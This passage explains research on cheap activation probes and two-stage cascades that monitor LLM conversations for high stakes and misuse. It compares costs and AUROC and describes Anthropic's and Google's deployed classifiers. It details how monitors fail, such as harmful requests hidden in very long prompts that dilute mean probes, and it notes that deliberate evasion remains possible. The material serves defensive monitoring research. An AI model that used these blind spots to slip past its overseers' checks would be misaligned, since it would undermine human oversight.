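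| Monitor | Cost as a share of the main model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier that costs 25% |

The compute figures for the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because the real values depend on confidential details of Anthropic's model. Performance is measured with log-space AUROC, which gives false-positive rates between 0.1% and 1% as much weight as those between 1% and 10%, whereas ordinary AUROC gives most of its weight to false-positive rates too high for any operator to accept. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement.

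### Sending uncertain cases to a text monitor

In a two-stage monitor, or cascade, the probe scores every conversation and a text monitor checks some of them. McKenzie and colleagues chose the conversations about which the probe was least certain:

1. The probe scores all the conversations.
2. The system finds the median score and selects the k% of conversations that rank closest to it. If k is 40, these are the conversations between the 30th and 70th percentiles.
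3. The text monitor scores the selected conversations.
4. Each selected conversation receives the average of its two scores. The others keep the probe's score.

The researchers used the median rather than 0.5 because the probes tended to understate the stakes, so 0.5 wasn't the point of greatest uncertainty. An operator can estimate the median from recent scores without knowing any labels.

For the ten invented conversations from the beginning, the probe's scores had an AUROC of 0.80, mainly because it rated the novelist's request (0.84) too high and the walker's joke about a mushroom (0.33) too low. Suppose a text monitor gives every high-stakes conversation 0.9 and every low-stakes one 0.1. If it checks the middle 40%, it corrects the score for the student's request about a film, among others, and the AUROC rises to 0.88. The novelist and the walker keep their misleading scores because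 they are just outside the selected range. If the monitor checks the middle 60%, the novelist's score falls to 0.47, the walker's rises to 0.615, and the ranking is perfect.

In the experiment, a finetuned Llama-8B that checked 40% of the conversations matched the average AUROC it reached when it scored all of them alone. Adding the finetuned Gemma-1B also improved on the probe, even though Gemma-1B was worse than the probe by itself. The two monitors evidently made different mistakes, so averaging their scores cancelled some of them out. Adding the prompted Gemma-1B, however, made the combined scores much worse than the probe's.

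The best text monitor, a prompted Llama-70B that scored every conversation, had a higher AUROC than any cascade that combined it with a probe. The cascade came close with a fraction of the compute, and for an operator with millions of conversations, that saving may matter more than the small difference in AUROC.

### Which conversations to check in ordinary traffic

McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this selection rule for deployment. They point out that a real system would use a high stakes score to flag a conversation for further processing, such as a check for deception, rather than to classify its stakes as accurately as possible.

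The rule also depends on test sets in which half of the conversations are high stakes. The median score then falls roughly at the boundary between high and low stakes, where a second opinion is most useful. If only 1% of conversations are high stakes, the median falls among low-stakes ones. Most high-stakes conversations would score near the top, and the text monitor would mostly review low-stakes ones. An operator with such traffic would do better to send the highest-scoring conversations to the second stage.

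Cunningham and colleagues used a rule of this kind. Their first stage treats everything below a threshold as harmless and passes the rest on. They give the cost of the system as

C₁ + f C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless inputs that the first stage passes on. They ignore harmful inputs because these are a negligible share of real traffic. The threshold also limits detection, since the second stage can't catch a case that it never receives.

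For a stakes probe with an AUROC of 0.916 and an 8B text monitor as the second stage, the bell-curve formula gives a rough idea of the trade-off:

| Low-stakes conversations passed on | High-stakes conversations passed on | Added compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 87% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 96% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% |

With a 5% threshold, even a perfect second stage would miss 38% of the high-stakes conversations. The false-positive rates of 20 to 40% that McKenzie and colleagues consider reasonable therefore suit a first stage. At those rates, the system would still use less than half the compute needed to run the 8B monitor on every conversation.

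In Anthropic's tests, screening inputs with the best first stages cut the compute used by the strongest classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happened because the first stage removed many inputs that would have caused false alarms in the second, but few harmful inputs.

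### Adapting a probe to its deployment

McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by training them further on as few as 32 labelled conversations from the test sources, half of them high-stakes. Probes trained only on the new conversations did worse, even with 256 of them, so the synthetic messages remained useful. Mixing the new conversations into the synthetic data from the start worked no better than adding them afterwards.

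This is a favourable test, because the additional training conversations came from the same sources as the test conversations and GPT-4o labelled both. An operator's traffic may change after the labelling. The comparison with text monitors is also unequal, because the researchers gave the additional examples only to the probes. With enough of these examples, the probes did better than the prompted Llama-70B, but a finetuned Llama-8B might have improved just as much.

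Collecting the examples could take more work than training on them. If 1% of traffic is high stakes, an operator has to label about 1,600 random conversations to find the 16 high-stakes ones needed for a balanced set of 32. Labelling only conversations that the probe scores highly would be faster, but it would not find the kinds of high-stakes conversations that the probe misses.

The operator can keep the other 1,584 conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared probes trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with probes trained on the same few positives and many more negatives (1,750 for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark). The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best types of probe.

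| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

The extra negatives therefore helped AUROC mainly when positives were very scarce. They helped less when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages, raising AUROC by 0.012 for probes with up to ten positives but lowering the true-positive rate by 3.1 points. Probes on larger models usually needed fewer positive examples. Spam is a simpler concept than high stakes, so a stakes probe may need more examples than these results suggest.

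### Why long inputs hide harmful requests

No conversation in the stakes data is longer than a few thousand tokens, but people now give models whole books or codebases. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes which average over all tokens do worse on long inputs, because the dangerous part may be a tiny fraction of the text. Their averaging probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model.

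Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts. When they tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, a linear mean probe missed 99% of the harmful requests and an attention probe missed 88%.

For example, suppose a harmful request has 1,000 tokens that each have a token score of 4, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. With 1,000 other tokens, a mean probe averages the token scores to 1.5 and gives a final score of 0.82. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is about −0.99 and the final score is 0.27, almost the same as for an entirely harmless prompt.

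An attention probe can resist this until there are too many other tokens. Suppose it weights each token of the request 148 times as heavily as any other token. With 1,000 other tokens, the request receives 99% of the total weight and the final score is 0.98. With 900,000 other tokens, their combined weight leaves the request with only 14% of the total, and the score falls to 0.43.

One remedy is to score short passages and use the highest result, which doesn't fall when the surrounding text gets longer. The moving-average probe of Cunningham and colleagues does this by updating a running score at each token:

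EMA_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 EMA_(t−1),

where s_t is the token's own score between 0 and 1. The final score is the highest value the running score reaches. If it stands at 0.1 and four tokens in a row score 0.9, it rises to 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. A single token with a score of 0.9 would raise it only to 0.5.

The drawback is that a long harmless input has many tokens that could score high. Kramár and colleagues therefore compared several other designs. Most first pass each hidden state through a small neural network. MultiMax probes then use several lists of weights, find the highest token score for each list and add up those scores. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

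| Monitor | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mean probe | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The rolling attention probe had few false positives or false negatives, although its training data included no long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, partly because long prompts produce so much data. For a model with hidden states the size of Llama-70B's, one layer would produce about 16 gigabytes for a million-token prompt, at two bytes per number.

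A probe's design affected its test error much more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. This typically lowered test error by only 0.003, whereas the typical probe of the best design had an error 0.039 lower than the typical linear mean probe. An automated search that used a language model to write and revise about 2,500 designs also produced probes similar to MultiMax.

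The rolling attention probe solved the length problem but still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash also had a slightly lower overall error (2.04% compared with 2.64%), in a measure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Even the best version of the probe had an error of 2.50% in the study's results table, which doesn't fit the study's claim that one of its probes outperformed every language model. The probe's main advantage was again its cost, less than a ten-thousandth of Flash's.

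### What Google and Anthropic deployed

Kramár and colleagues combined the rolling attention probe with a prompted Gemini model. The system uses the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high and sends the remaining cases to Gemini. Sending 8% of the prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than either monitor alone. Another setting did better than Gemini Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The confidence intervals for most of these settings overlap, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy.

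The study's findings informed the misuse probes that Google put into Gemini, but its main text omits which design Google deployed and how that design performs on live traffic. The study's error rates come from constructed test sets.

Anthropic has published more about its deployed system. Its first classifiers, which were separate language models, increased compute costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 2026 replacement, in which a linear probe screens every exchange between a user and Claude. If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier makes the final decision. The first stage can therefore have a fairly high false-alarm rate.

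Anthropic reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over one month. The company estimates that the system would add about 1% to compute costs on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. These are the company's own figures, and they concern misuse, mainly requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But they show that a developer can run a probe on all its traffic without many wrongful refusals if a stronger monitor makes the final decision.

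The company also found that the probe and the separate classifier complement each other, as McKenzie and colleagues found when detecting high-stakes conversations. This may be only because the two make different mistakes, so it doesn't show that the hidden states contain information missing from the text. Deliberate evasion is also still possible, and McKenzie and colleagues advise against relying on a single probe for critical safety decisions.

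### Requiring evidence from several passages

Monitors that rely on the single most suspicious passage can give false alarms when harmless experts use alarming terms. For example, a biologist might mention a dangerous pathogen once in a long conversation about vaccines. To reduce such errors, He, Sel and colleagues developed a probe that gives a high score only when several passages are suspicious (*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, 2026). They tested it on weapons-related requests and on the stakes datasets of McKenzie and colleagues.

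He and colleagues started with a probe from Anthropic's recent work that averages token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. During training, that probe gives the most weight to the highest-scoring windows, so one alarming passage can dominate. They instead take the average of the eight highest-scoring windows. Suppose one window in a harmless conversation scores 4 and all the others score −2, while a harmful conversation's eight highest-scoring windows each score 2. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring window would give the harmless conversation the higher score, 4 against 2. Averaging the top eight gives the harmless conversation a score of (4 − 7 × 2) / 8 = −1.25 and the harmful one a score of 2.

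During training, the method also penalizes window scores that vary widely within a harmless conversation, which discourages isolated peaks. It does not apply this penalty to harmful conversations, because the evidence in them may be scattered.

The table shows the improvement in log-space AUROC over the earlier probe, in percentage points.

| Probed model | Chemical weapons | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
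| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The new probe's gains on the stakes data are small, and other types of probe did up to 1.4 points better. On Llama, a finetuned text classifier reached 74.0%, compared with 66.5% for the new probe. He and colleagues suggest the gains are small because the definition of high stakes is looser than the expert rules behind the weapons data, and because the conversations are shorter, averaging about 300 tokens compared with 3,000 in the weapons data.

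Conversation length is a convincing explanation for at least one dataset. Prompts in Aya Redteaming average 23 tokens, and a prompt of that length has only eight overlapping 16-token windows. Averaging the eight highest-scoring windows therefore means averaging all of them.

He and colleagues also changed which numbers the probe reads. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream. In the tests on chemical weapons, probes that read the MLP outputs did 6.6 to 12 points better than those that read the residual stream. For stakes, the researchers chose the attention outputs because those worked best. The residual stream that McKenzie and colleagues used may therefore not be the best source for a stakes probe.

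This probe reads many layers and has about 262,000 weights. That is 16 times as many as the attention probe on Llama-70B, which has 16,384, but far fewer than the 8 billion parameters in a text monitor.

### Privacy

The low cost of probes also makes them easier to misuse. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for sensitive attributes, such as users' vulnerabilities or private emotional states, could make targeted manipulation and surveillance easier. Running a large text monitor on every conversation is expensive, which discourages companies from searching millions of users for those who are lonely or desperate. A company that already has a probe for stakes can add one for loneliness at almost no extra cost.

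The two are hard to separate. One of the 17 impact factors behind the stakes data is "emotional or cognitive vulnerability", which accounts for 442 of the training messages, so a stakes probe is trained partly on messages about vulnerable people. An operator can use its score to send a distressed user's conversation to a more careful monitor, or to identify people who might be easy to influence. Because the same probe serves both uses, protection has to come from rules about who may see the scores, how long the operator keeps them and what it may use them for.

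Stored hidden states need protection too. An operator may want to keep them to train new probes without running the model again. But Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm that can recover a text, given the model and the text's hidden states at every position. Deleting the conversations while keeping all their hidden states would therefore not make the conversations private.
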